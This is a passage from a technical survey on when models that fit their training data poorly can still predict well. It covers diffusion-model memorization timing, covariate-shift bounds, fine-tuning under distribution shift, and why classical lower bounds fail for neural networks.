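Locality is a hard bias, so a strictly local network can't reach the unrestricted optimum however long it trains. Other networks could reach it, but their training ends first. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long reaching it takes. They trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 grayscale face images, each 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

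Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. The network began copying training images after about 300 steps per image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. With only about 330 images, it would start copying as soon as it produced good pictures.

The training loss fell below the test loss some time before the model began copying its training images. A diffusion model can therefore have a lower loss on its training images than on new ones and still generate original images.

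Doubling the width of the network roughly halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time before it started copying. The minimum number of training images needed to separate these two times stayed about the same. These results cover networks with 1 to 16 million parameters.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, explain the two times with the same kind of calculation that describes a student network learning some components of its teacher's function faster than others. Suppose each of n training images has d pixels and appears with m different draws of noise. Ignoring constant factors, the time needed to learn a component of strength λ is

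time = nm / (dλ).

Components that describe the whole population of images have a strength of about nm/d, so the time to learn them does not depend on n, the number of images. Components tied to the noise on individual images have a strength of about m, and the time to learn them is about n/d, which grows in proportion to n.

These slow components exist only if the network sees each image with more than one draw of noise, but beyond that m cancels out. This fits an earlier finding by Bonnaire and colleagues that larger training sets still delayed copying when every step used every training image, so that all images had appeared equally often.

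The calculation assumes very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. Urfin and colleagues also found the two groups of components in ordinary U-Nets, and a penalty aimed at the slow group suppressed copying. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same proportional growth in another theoretical model, where the length of the safe period also depends on how much the images within each class vary.

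Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and confirmed that the time to memorization is proportional to the number of training images. Larger networks memorized sooner, but they also made better images before that point. They consider it largely settled that commercial-scale models rarely copy their training images because, with so many images, copying would take longer than anyone trains. They also cite work showing that large training steps can prevent a network from settling into the optimum, which is typically a very narrow minimum.

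Timing explains why a network doesn't go on to copy its data, but not why the first function it learns produces convincing pictures. Marion and Wu call the second question more pressing. The work on wave patterns and patches partly answers it for convolutional networks.

### Between learning and copying

Diffusion models shift gradually from generating new images to copying training images. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) divides the period before copying into an early phase, when what the model learns does not depend on the particular training sample, and a later phase, when it is already biased toward that sample. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) finds that models reproduce parts of training examples before whole examples, and copy common kinds of example earlier than rare ones. In the image classifiers that Feldman and Zhang studied,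 by contrast, the most strongly memorized images included many unusual ones.

A model can also be close to its training optimum on some inputs and far from it on others. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared networks of four sizes with the exact optimum on ImageNet. The networks closely matched the optimum on noisy versions of training images but departed from it on other inputs, where larger networks departed further. The training loss depends almost entirely on the noisy training images, so it could be close to its minimum even in a model that generates new images. It is therefore unclear how far above the minimum the loss must stay for a model to generate new images.

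### New images instead of correct answers

A classifier can often memorize labels without harm, sometimes even when the labels are wrong, but an image generator that repeats its training data has failed at its task. Benign overfitting therefore has no counterpart at the diffusion optimum, where the model reproduces its training images, and a training loss above the attainable minimum can be necessary for generating new ones.

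The training loss is also only an indirect measure of success. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty (not copying the training images) from fidelity (matching the true distribution of images). A model that outputs pure noise is perfectly novel, and one that copies its training set has high fidelity. In their experiments, the generated images temporarily moved further from the true distribution while the training loss was low. They did not find the cause, and did not see the effect in similar experiments on ImageNet.

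Test loss is also an incomplete measure. It can reveal memorization, but it correlates poorly with how good the images look. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) describes recent doubts about whether a falling test loss is enough to show that a diffusion model generalizes, and cites an analysis in which memorization is strongest at intermediate noise levels. A test loss averaged over all noise levels could therefore hide it.

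Engineers therefore often judge a generator by the statistical distance between its images and real ones. Marion and Wu measured this distance to both the training set and the test set. The two distances stayed almost equal even as the model went from making new images to copying training images, because the training and test sets were so similar.

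## Test data from a different distribution

The lower bounds so far relate a model's training error to its error on new points from the same distribution. How much they weaken on data from a different distribution depends on how much the two distributions overlap.

### How much the distributions overlap

Suppose that the test distribution gives every region of inputs at least c times the probability that the training distribution gives it. Suppose also that labels depend on inputs in the same way under both. This second condition is covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a change in the inputs alone. Then, for any non-negative loss,

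expected loss on the test distribution ≥ c × expected loss on the training distribution.

We can treat the test distribution as a mixture in which a share c of the points comes from the training distribution and the remaining 1 − c from another. The training share contributes c times the model's loss on the training distribution, and the rest contributes at least zero.

In the loan example, a fifth of the borrowers were self-employed. At a new bank, only a tenth are, and each group is otherwise the same. The probability of a self-employed borrower has halved and that of a salaried one has risen, so c is 0.5. A model with a 20% error rate on the old population therefore has an error rate of at least 10% at the new bank. The model that is wrong about every self-employed borrower and no one else has an error rate of exactly 10% there.

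This bound can be combined with the earlier ones. For the ten-parameter class, uniform convergence implied that a model with 30% training error has at least 26.6% error on the training distribution, so its error at the new bank is at least 13.3%. For a learner that exactly minimizes a penalized loss, the expected loss at the new bank is at least half the expected training loss.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes an older guarantee that the two accuracies differ by at most a distance between the distributions. One such distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same region, which is 0.1 for the two banks. An error of 30% on the old population then implies an error of at least 20% at the new bank, a stronger bound than the 15% from the ratio. For an error of 5%, the guarantee gives no useful lower bound, while the ratio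 still gives 2.5%.

The ratio c can be tiny even when the shift looks mild. Suppose each input has 100 independent yes-or-no features, and the share of "yes" for every feature falls from 50% in the training distribution to 45% in the test distribution. An input with 100 yeses is then 0.9¹⁰⁰ times as probable as it was in training, so c is about 0.00003. If the test distribution leaves out any region that the training distribution covers, c is zero.

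One can repair the bound when the missing region is small. If the region has probability a under the training distribution, and the ratio is at least c everywhere else, then for losses between 0 and 1

test loss ≥ c × (loss on the training distribution − a).

If the test data avoid the whole training region, a is 1 and no bound remains.

Proofs that a model will do well on shifted data assume that the training data cover the regions where the test points fall. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that the nearest-neighbor rule's error on the new distribution is at most twice the best possible error, plus terms that depend on the labels and the dimension. This bound holds under covariate shift when the ratio of the test distribution to the training distribution is bounded.

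Importance weighting, a common correction for covariate shift, multiplies the loss on each training point by the ratio of the test density to the training density at that point. Mistakes where the test density is zero don't affect the test error and get a weight of zero, so a model can have a high training error but a weighted training error near zero.

### A model that is wrong only where nobody tests it

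A linear function of two features gives the extreme case. Let the true function be

y = 3x₁ + 4x₂,

with no noise in the labels. In the training data, x₁ varies with mean 0 and variance 1, and x₂ is always 0. In the test data, x₂ varies in this way and x₁ is always 0. A learner that returns −x₁ + 4x₂ has a squared training error of (3 + 1)² = 16, worse than the 9 it would get by always predicting zero. Its test error is zero.

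The minimum-norm interpolator returns 3x₁ instead. It fits the training data perfectly, and its test error is 16.

A second coefficient of 4 fits the training data no better than any other value, because x₂ is 0 in every training input. The correct value must come from elsewhere. A scientist might know it from a physical law and fix it in advance, or the learner might have estimated it in pretraining from other data in which x₂ varied.

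An architecture can also supply the second coefficient, but this may make test error depend on training error again. Suppose the architecture forces the coefficients into the ratio 3 to 4. A learner that gets 3 from the training data then gets 4 as well, even though x₂ never varies in that data. But a learner that estimates the first coefficient as −1 gets −4/3 for the second, and its test error is about 28. With this architecture, test error is always 16/9 times training error. To predict well despite a bad fit, a learner needs a source for the second coefficient that does not depend on its estimate of the first.

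### Averaging over all possible targets

Without such a source, training error carries no information about unseen points. Suppose three voters each vote +1 or −1, and a learner has to predict the majority. In the training data, voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1, so the learner sees only six of the eight possible combinations of votes.

There are four ways to label the two unseen combinations. If every function of the three votes is equally likely to be the true one, all four remain equally likely whatever the six training labels are. Any prediction is then right on one of the two combinations on average, so a model that gets all six training labels wrong does as well on the unseen pair as one that gets all six right.

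This is a small case of David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) states that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all yes-or-no classification problems. The result holds only for unseen examples. If the test data included all eight combinations equally often, a model that had fitted the six seen ones would be right on seven of the eight, on average, and a model that had got all six wrong would be right on one.

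When the target is the majority, the rule "always answer −1" is wrong on four of the six training combinations (67% error) and right on both unseen ones. Under a uniform prior, this is luck, since the same rule fails just as often for other targets.

Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems are not uniformly distributed. Almost all the functions in a uniform average have no pattern. At most about one in 524,000 strings of bits has a description 20 bits shorter than itself. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of most of the tables they tried, far more than would be plausible if the labels were random. They also found that language models give higher probability to simple sequences, even before any training.

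If simple functions are more likely to be true, fitting the training data matters again, because a simple function that matches many labels is probably right about others. But Goldblum and colleagues treat test points outside the training distribution as a separate question from which problems a learner can solve. Their argument doesn't guarantee that the simplest pattern in the training region continues beyond it.

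### Which function a network picks where it has no data

The voting example also shows what can go wrong with a preference for simple functions. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, extending their work from 2023, studied what networks predict on combinations of bits that never occur in training. Any function of the three votes is a sum of products of votes, and the majority is

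½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The degree of a term is the number of votes it multiplies, so this function has degree 3. On the training data, either x₁ or x₂ is 1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always zero. Adding any multiple of this product changes no training prediction. Adding x₃/2 times the product cancels the term of degree 3 and leaves

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

Abbe and colleagues call this the min-degree interpolator. Of all functions that fit the training data exactly, it puts the least weight on terms of the highest degree, then the least on the next highest, and so on. When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, the correct answer is −1, but the interpolator predicts 2x₃ − 1, which is 1 or −3. Its squared error is 4 in both cases, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

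Abbe and colleagues prove that three simple kinds of model, random features models and two kinds of linear network, have this bias when the function depends on only a few of the input bits. In their experiments, Transformers that read the whole input at once tended to have it too. The bias can weaken with very large learning rates, with other architectures, or when the function depends on many bits. They use it to explain why networks that learn a logical function on short inputs can fail on longer ones.

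The analysis assumes zero training error, so it doesn't cover models that fit badly. It shows that a strong inductive bias can lead to wrong predictions in an unseen region even after a perfect fit. If the true function had been the degree-2 one, the same bias would have led to correct predictions everywhere.

### Keeping what pretraining supplied

Pretraining is the most common source of information about regions that the training data miss. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Last-layer training, or linear probing, keeps the pretrained features fixed and adjusts only the final layer, which turns them into an answer.

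The two-feature example shows how these can differ. Suppose pretraining has produced the single feature 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which has the right ratio, and the last layer multiplies it by a number v that starts at 0. Training only the last layer to fit 3x₁ sets v to 5, so the model computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, which is correct everywhere.

Full fine-tuning also trains the coefficients inside the feature, but the 0.8 never changes because x₂ is always 0 in training. Gradient descent raises v and the 0.6 together until their product is 3. With small steps, v ends at about 1.68 and the 0.6 becomes about 1.78. The fitted model's coefficient on x₂ is then 1.68 × 0.8, or about 1.34 instead of 4, and the squared test error is about 7. Both methods fit the training data exactly, but full fine-tuning distorts the feature.

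Stopping early doesn't help, because v would have to reach 5 but never gets past 1.68. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks with more input dimensions than the training data cover. If the pretrained features are good enough and the last layer starts from zero or at random, the test error of full fine-tuning on the shifted distribution never falls below a positive bound during training.

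In this example, last-layer training fits the training data no worse than full fine-tuning. But when the pretrained features are slightly wrong, full fine-tuning can fit the training data exactly and last-layer training can't. Kumar and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning then has lower error on the training distribution. They also prove that, as the features approach the ideal ones, last-layer training's error on the shifted test data becomes negligible compared with full fine-tuning's. So when the features are good but not perfect, the method that fits the training data less well can predict much better under shift.

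They tested this on image classifiers with ten shifted test sets. In one case, networks trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. In another, networks trained on satellite images of North America had to classify images of Africa and Europe.

| Method | Average accuracy on the training distribution | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
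| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Last-layer training beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers had tried to reproduce the original data closely. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data to choose the stopping time and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for last-layer training.

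The method in the last row fits the last layer first and then fine-tunes all the layers. In the two-feature example, v is already 5 when full fine-tuning begins, so it changes nothing. In one of the image experiments, this order changed the features about a twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. The method had the best average accuracy on both the training distribution and the shifted data, so doing well under shift did not require a worse fit to the training distribution.

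All the accuracies in the table are for images that the networks had not trained on, so the experiments compare two kinds of test accuracy and do not measure how badly each network fitted its training points. An accuracy of 82.9% is also hardly a bad fit.

Later work has mostly kept the advice. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found that training the last layer first also beat ordinary fine-tuning for language models, both on the training distribution and under shift. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) lists last-layer training, alone or as a first step, among the common remedies for performance loss under shift. *FACT* (2026) uses Kumar and colleagues' result to argue against full fine-tuning when labels are few.

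The initial weights of the last layer matter, as the theory predicts. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which fully fine-tuned language models did well on shifted data. Those studies started with the pretrained last layer, whereas Kumar and colleagues started with a random one, so the results are not directly comparable.

### Accuracies that rise together

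Miller and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution usually also had higher accuracy on shifted data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbor and random forests to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on held-back data from the training distribution against its accuracy on shifted data. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points usually lay close to a straight line. If networks often gained accuracy on shifted data by losing it on the training distribution, the two accuracies should have moved in opposite directions.

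| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | Share of variation that the line explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a close reproduction | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | The worst-performing region in later years | 162 | 0.984 |

Models generally lost accuracy under shift, but the ones that did best on the training distribution also did best on the shifted data. Training for less time or with stronger regularization, which tends to leave a worse fit, moved models along the same line relating the two accuracies. So in these cases, stopping before a network had learned its task lowered both.

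These patterns are much tighter than the guarantees from overlap, which allow a wide range of accuracies on the shifted data for each accuracy on the training distribution. Miller and colleagues offer a model with bell-shaped data as a possible explanation, but do not claim that the pattern must hold. They also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (random guessing) to 95% at a new hospital.

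### Accuracies that move apart

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17, each for 1 to 10 passes through the data. Within almost every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the training hospitals and lowered it at the new hospital. The pattern was clearer when they also trained sets of classifiers to rely on different features. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy on the training hospitals up to a point and then fell.

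Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they sampled too narrow a range of models. Keeping only the models trained for ten passes, and plotting all ten networks together, hid the decline completely. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. The usual cause is a feature that helps on one distribution and misleads on the other, such as a background that appears with cows in the training data and with camels in the test data. A model that relies less on the background is less accurate on the training distribution and more accurate on the test distribution.

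Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, address training error more directly, because they separated models that fitted every training label from models that did not. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, after making the geographic region correlated with the label and adding label noise with probability 0.5. The test images came from the original collection, without the added correlation.

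| Training labels | Fit to the training labels | Relation between accuracy on the training distribution and under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Exact | Positive |
| Noisy | Exact | Negative |
| Noisy | Not exact | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

All the networks in the first two rows have zero training error, so training error doesn't distinguish the better ones from the worse. Those in the last row fitted less closely because of early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller size. The comparison concerns the direction of the relation and does not establish that networks with an inexact fit were more accurate under shift.

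Their explanation is that a network fits wrong labels by using features irrelevant to the task. On the training distribution, these features may do little harm, because their effects mostly cancel. A shift that moves many of them in an unfavorable direction makes the effects add up. For a linear classifier that uses k irrelevant features, Sanyal and colleagues prove that a random shift reverses a positive answer with probability at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

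Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on the irrelevant features, γ is the average push against the classifier per unit of weight, σ measures the randomness of the shift, and C is the classifier's largest positive score before the shift. The proof requires C to be at most τγk. With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the probability is at least 34% for 30 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% for 100.

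In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it on test data from a different distribution, because the classifier had more wrong labels to fit and used more irrelevant features to fit them. Without label noise, larger training sets didn't cause this drop in accuracy.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the straight lines are good evidence that such conflicts are rare. It derives conditions under which a shifted test set reveals that a model relies on misleading features, and shows that the positive line disappears under those conditions. Most of the benchmarks it examines still show the line, which suggests that they do not test for this reliance.

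An average over a test set can also hide a subset on which the correlation reverses. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,800 classifiers of chest X-rays on images from a new hospital system. The correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. An optimizer chose this subset to minimize the correlation, so it is not a typical sample, but the paper also checked the result on models not used to choose it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. On another dataset, of objects in different artistic styles, the correlation was clearly negative only in a small subset, 6% to 8% of the images.

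Accuracy on one shifted test set is also weak evidence of accuracy on another. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. The 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open language model, had 96.1% accuracy on its training distribution, 86.0% on one shifted set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. Boglioni and colleagues then removed the part of each result that could be predicted from accuracy on the training distribution, and checked whether the remainders rose and fell together during training. For one pair of test sets, the correlation was 0.58 in SmolLM and −0.93 in the smallest OLMo2 model, although both were trained on the same dataset.

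## Why the lower bounds do not reach neural networks

Each lower bound so far assumes a small class of functions, exact minimization, stability, or a prior without structure. Neural networks can violate all of these assumptions. These proofs therefore can't rule out a network that fits its training data badly and still predicts well, though this doesn't prove that such a network exists.

### A network that is wrong only at its training points

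The bounds for small classes hold for every function in the class. No such bound is possible for large neural networks, because some of them are wrong on every training point and right almost everywhere else.

One can build such a network from ReLUs, or rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Two ReLUs add up to an absolute value, since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). A network with two hidden layers can therefore compute a spike around the training point xᵢ,

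bᵢ(x) = max(0, 1 − (sum of |x − xᵢ| over all d coordinates) / r).

The spike has height 1 at xᵢ and falls to zero at a distance of r. Suppose the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1 and g is an accurate network whose sign gives the predicted label. Define

f(x) = g(x) − Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) + yᵢ) bᵢ(x).

If no spike reaches another training point, then f(xᵢ) = −yᵢ, so f gets every training label wrong, whether or not the labels are noisy. Outside the spikes, f equals g.

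For example, take 1,000 training points spread uniformly over a ten-dimensional unit cube, and let r = 0.1. Each spike covers a volume of at most (2r)ᵈ/d!, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Together, the spikes raise the test error by less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹, although the training error is 100%. The spikes require 20,000 units in the first hidden layer and 1,000 in the second. Forbidding steep functions would do little to prevent this in high dimensions. With r = 0.3, the slopes are only a third as steep, and the spikes still cover less than two millionths of the cube.

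*Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves that the opposite kind of network also exists when the data have a bounded density and a minimum distance between the two classes. For any training set from such a distribution, some network fits every label but is at most 51% accurate on fresh points. Its number of parameters grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of examples. So we can't infer anything about a network's test error from its training error without knowing how someone found it.

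Feldman's theorem on rare cases applies to every learner when inputs can repeat exactly. For inputs that never do, it assumes coupling, meaning that the learner treats a training example much like its neighbors. A network with spikes has no coupling, so the theorem does not cover it for such inputs.

### An accurate network that fails on a sample it never saw

Gradient descent reduces training error, so it is unlikely to produce spikes that raise it. Applying uniform convergence only to the networks that training finds could therefore exclude those spikes, but Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019 that this can still fail. In their construction, as Bartlett and Long describe it, a trained network predicts accurately but does badly on a transformed version of its training sample, even though the transformed sample was as likely to occur as the original.

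A linear classifier can show how this happens. Suppose each input has one informative entry, equal to 7.07 times the label, and 10,000 entries of bell-curve noise with variance 1. The learner gets its weights by multiplying each of 100 training inputs by its label and adding up the results, which is equivalent to one step of gradient descent from zero. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training sample, while keeping the labels and informative entries, gives a new sample that is as likely as the old one because the noise is symmetric.

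| Points | Typical score for the correct label | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own training sample | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Fresh points | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| The training sample with its noise reversed | −5,000 | 1,000 |

A positive score means a correct answer. The informative entry contributes 5,000 to the score in every row. On the training points, the noise in each point also matches noise that training added to the weights, which contributes another 10,000. Reversing the noise in the points changes that contribution to −10,000 and brings the total to about −5,000. The classifier is wrong on nearly every point of the reversed sample, although it makes only about 3 mistakes per 10 million fresh points.

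A uniform bound must hold for every function in a class fixed before the sample is drawn. Any class that contains the learner's typical results also contains classifiers like this one. If the reversed sample were the training set, the class would contain an accurate function with a training error near 100%. A two-sided bound, which limits the difference between training and test error in both directions, must therefore allow a difference of nearly 100 percentage points.

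Bartlett and Long point out that this rules out only proofs of bad prediction, which have to show that good functions are unlikely to do badly on the sample. It does not rule out one-sided bounds that guarantee good prediction.

One-sided bounds also have limits. Bartlett and Long study bounds on excess error that use only the learned function, the sample size and the confidence level, hold for a broad family of distributions, and do not get much worse when the sample doubles. For the minimum-norm interpolator, they prove that any such bound must sometimes stay above a fixed constant while the true excess error shrinks to zero.

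The proof compares a population in which inputs never repeat with one that has finitely many inputs, where many test points also appear in the training data. If there are as many possible inputs as training draws, about 37% of them appear exactly once in training. The interpolator has fitted the noise in those labels, so its expected squared error on those inputs is twice the noise variance. After averaging the labels of repeated inputs, the learner can return the same function for both populations, so any bound based on that function has the same value for both.

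The classifier in the table fits its training sample perfectly and fails on a sample it did not train on, so it is not an example of a model that fits badly and predicts well. The construction rules out a method of proof, but it does not affect arguments that always pair a learner with its own sample, such as the exchange argument and the stability bounds.

### Stopping before the minimum

The exchange argument applies to networks of any size, but only if the learner minimizes its penalized training loss exactly. As Ghorbani and colleagues put it, training a network selects one of many near-minimizers rather than computing a unique minimizer. These near-minimizers can have widely different test errors, so the choice of algorithm is part of the inductive bias.

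Early stopping can break the argument even in linear regression. In a direction where the training inputs have strength s, stopping gradient descent at time t has the same effect as a ridge penalty of

s / (exp(ts) − 1).

This penalty depends on the training inputs, and the exchange argument requires a penalty that doesn't depend on the data.

The inequality does survive the first step of training. Suppose the initial weights are independent of the data, and the learner takes one small step of size η down the gradient of the training loss. If v is the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all the weights, then to a first approximation

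expected test loss − expected training loss = ηv/n.

The first step reduces the training loss by η times the squared length of the training gradient, and reduces the test loss, on average, by η times the squared length of the true gradient. Sampling noise makes the training gradient's squared length larger than the true gradient's by v/n on average. This holds for any network with a smooth loss. After the first step, however, the weights depend on the sample, and the calculation no longer determines which loss is lower.

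As with exact minimizers, the inequality doesn't bound excess error. A learner that happens to start at the true weights can stop immediately and have no excess error.

### When the loss is not the error

The regression theorem of Cheng and colleagues measures both fit and prediction by squared error. Classifiers are usually trained on cross-entropy, and a network with higher training cross-entropy than another can make fewer mistakes on new data.

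*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1. It constructs a distribution and a network size for which some network of that size is at least 99% accurate. With enough data, however, every network of that size that minimizes the training cross-entropy is at most 60% accurate. The 99% accurate network has a higher training loss than these minimizers. The distribution contains outliers, which a small network can fit only by losing accuracy elsewhere.

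The problem disappears when the network is wide enough. If a network with W₀ hidden units can classify the distribution with some margin, then any minimizer of the cross-entropy becomes accurate as the width and the number of examples both grow. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a wide network can always reduce it by making its predictions more confident, for example by combining many copies of the small accurate network. Any minimizer must have cross-entropy at least as low as that combination.

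Squared loss works differently because it reaches its minimum when the network outputs the exact labels. Yu and colleagues show that, for some distribution and any number of examples, a sufficiently wide network can minimize squared loss and still be at most 50% accurate. A theorem about networks therefore has to specify both the loss and which minimizer the training method reaches.

### Why even the kernel approximation escapes

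When a network is very wide and training barely changes its weights, a first-order approximation around the initial weights describes it well. This approximation is a linear model in a huge number of features, or equivalently a kernel method. With squared loss, such networks are the closest to the linear regression problem.

It still doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, which require the ratio of features to examples to approach a fixed number, but here the number of features grows without limit. The features also differ so much in strength that the bound becomes vacuous, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

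The behavior is also different. Ghorbani and colleagues find that when inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere, kernel ridge regression has the same limiting test error for every penalty from zero up to some threshold. A learner can therefore fit the training data less closely with almost no increase in test error.

In the earlier case of 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 examples, the kernel can learn only the linear part of the true function. Ignoring constant factors, each linear component has a strength of about 100, compared with 1 for the kernel's built-in penalty. The table uses the earlier formulas for the share of a component that reaches fresh predictions and the share left unfitted in training.

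| Added penalty | Share of the linear part learned | Share of everything else left unfitted in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 98.0% | about 50% |

Adding the penalty raises the training error from zero to about a quarter of the variance of everything the kernel can't learn, including the noise. The part of the test error that comes from shrinking the linear component rises only from 0.01% to 0.04% of that component's variance. In linear regression, a similar increase in training error would raise the test error substantially, because the model has no separate spikes to reduce.

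Ghorbani and colleagues prove a lower bound for kernel methods, but it doesn't depend on training error. With far fewer than d³ examples, no kernel method of this type can predict x₁³ − 3x₁ better than a constant, however closely it fits the training data. For d = 1,000, d³ is a billion.

This lower bound applies to the linear approximation, but not to networks that change their features during training. When the true function is a single neuron, the approximation keeps a positive error if the number of neurons grows only as a power of d. However, earlier work that Ghorbani and colleagues cite proves that gradient descent on a one-neuron network learns the same function efficiently.

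### A prior that nobody can write down

The regression theorem and Feldman's theorem average over a prior, and a network's inductive bias may match real tasks much better than those priors do.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, analyze a learner whose preference is explicit. It draws network weights at random, again and again, until a network fits every training label. The true function comes from a smaller network, the teacher. If p is the probability that a random network computes exactly the same function as the teacher, then

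(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

A simple function can have a fairly large p because many settings of the weights compute it. If each neuron has a scaling factor and the learner sets one to zero, that neuron's incoming weights make no difference, so every choice of them gives the same function. A uniform distribution over weights is therefore a very uneven distribution over functions.

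For example, a teacher network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons has 1,152 parameters. A student with the same inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has about 1.1 million. Each parameter can take 16 values. For the student's error to be below 10% with 95% probability, the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues requires about 142,000 training examples. A bound that counts all the functions the student's parameters could represent would require about 31 million.

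This is an upper bound on error for a learner that fits every training example, so it doesn't show that fitting badly is safe. Buzaglo and colleagues extend it to a learner that stops at a nonzero training error, but the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The result shows how different a network's prior can be from the bell-curve prior of the regression theorem. If real tasks resemble small teachers, they may have far fewer unknowns than labels, which would let a learner average out the noise, as in the sparse regression example.

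Nobody knows how small the teacher is for a real task. Buzaglo and colleagues note that no network has zero test error even on simple image datasets, so no one has found an exact teacher to measure. They calculate that for their bound to match the 25% test error of a ResNet50 on ImageNet, there would have to be a teacher with about 159,000 parameters and a twentieth as many channels in each layer. They can't check whether such a teacher exists.

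### What the data can't certify

Measuring the excess error of a badly fitting network directly might avoid the prior, but excess error also depends on the lowest test error that any network in the class could reach, which is hard to bound from below. The network's own test error is much easier to estimate well, using held-back data.

*Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) studies lower bounds, valid for every data distribution, on the lowest test error in a model class. Such a bound is easy to find when the class can't fit the training points. With 95% confidence, the lowest test error is at least 0.05 times the lowest training error. If no function in the class gets below 30% error on the sample, then, at the same confidence, every function has a test error of at least 1.5%. For large samples and bounded losses, the bound can be much closer to 30%.

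When the class can fit N points exactly, and N is much larger than the square of the sample size n, no useful bound exists. Any procedure that is valid with probability 1 − α can report a positive lower bound with probability at most

α + n²/(2N).

We can see why by drawing N points from the true distribution and treating them as a new population. Some function in the class fits this population perfectly, so the correct lower bound there is zero. A sample of n draws from the new population looks like a sample from the original distribution unless it contains the same point twice, which has probability at most n²/(2N). A procedure that returns a positive bound for the original distribution would therefore return one almost as often for the new population, where it would be wrong.

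The limit is 5.5% when there are 10,000 examples, the class can fit 10 billion points and α = 5%. A procedure that returned a positive bound 5% of the time, regardless of the data, would do almost as well.

When a class can fit between n and n² points, whether a useful bound exists depends on the class. Müller and colleagues show that one can exist for functions that take a limited number of values, even when they fit the sample perfectly. For linear functions, no useful bound is possible once the class can fit many more than n points.

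Suppose a very large network has 30% error on both its training data and held-out data. Without assumptions about the distribution, we can't show from the data that every other network in the class would also have substantial error. Someone might find a better network, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists.

### Lower bounds for networks that do fit

Researchers have proved lower bounds for neural networks, but these bounds are on the number of examples required by networks that fit their training data.

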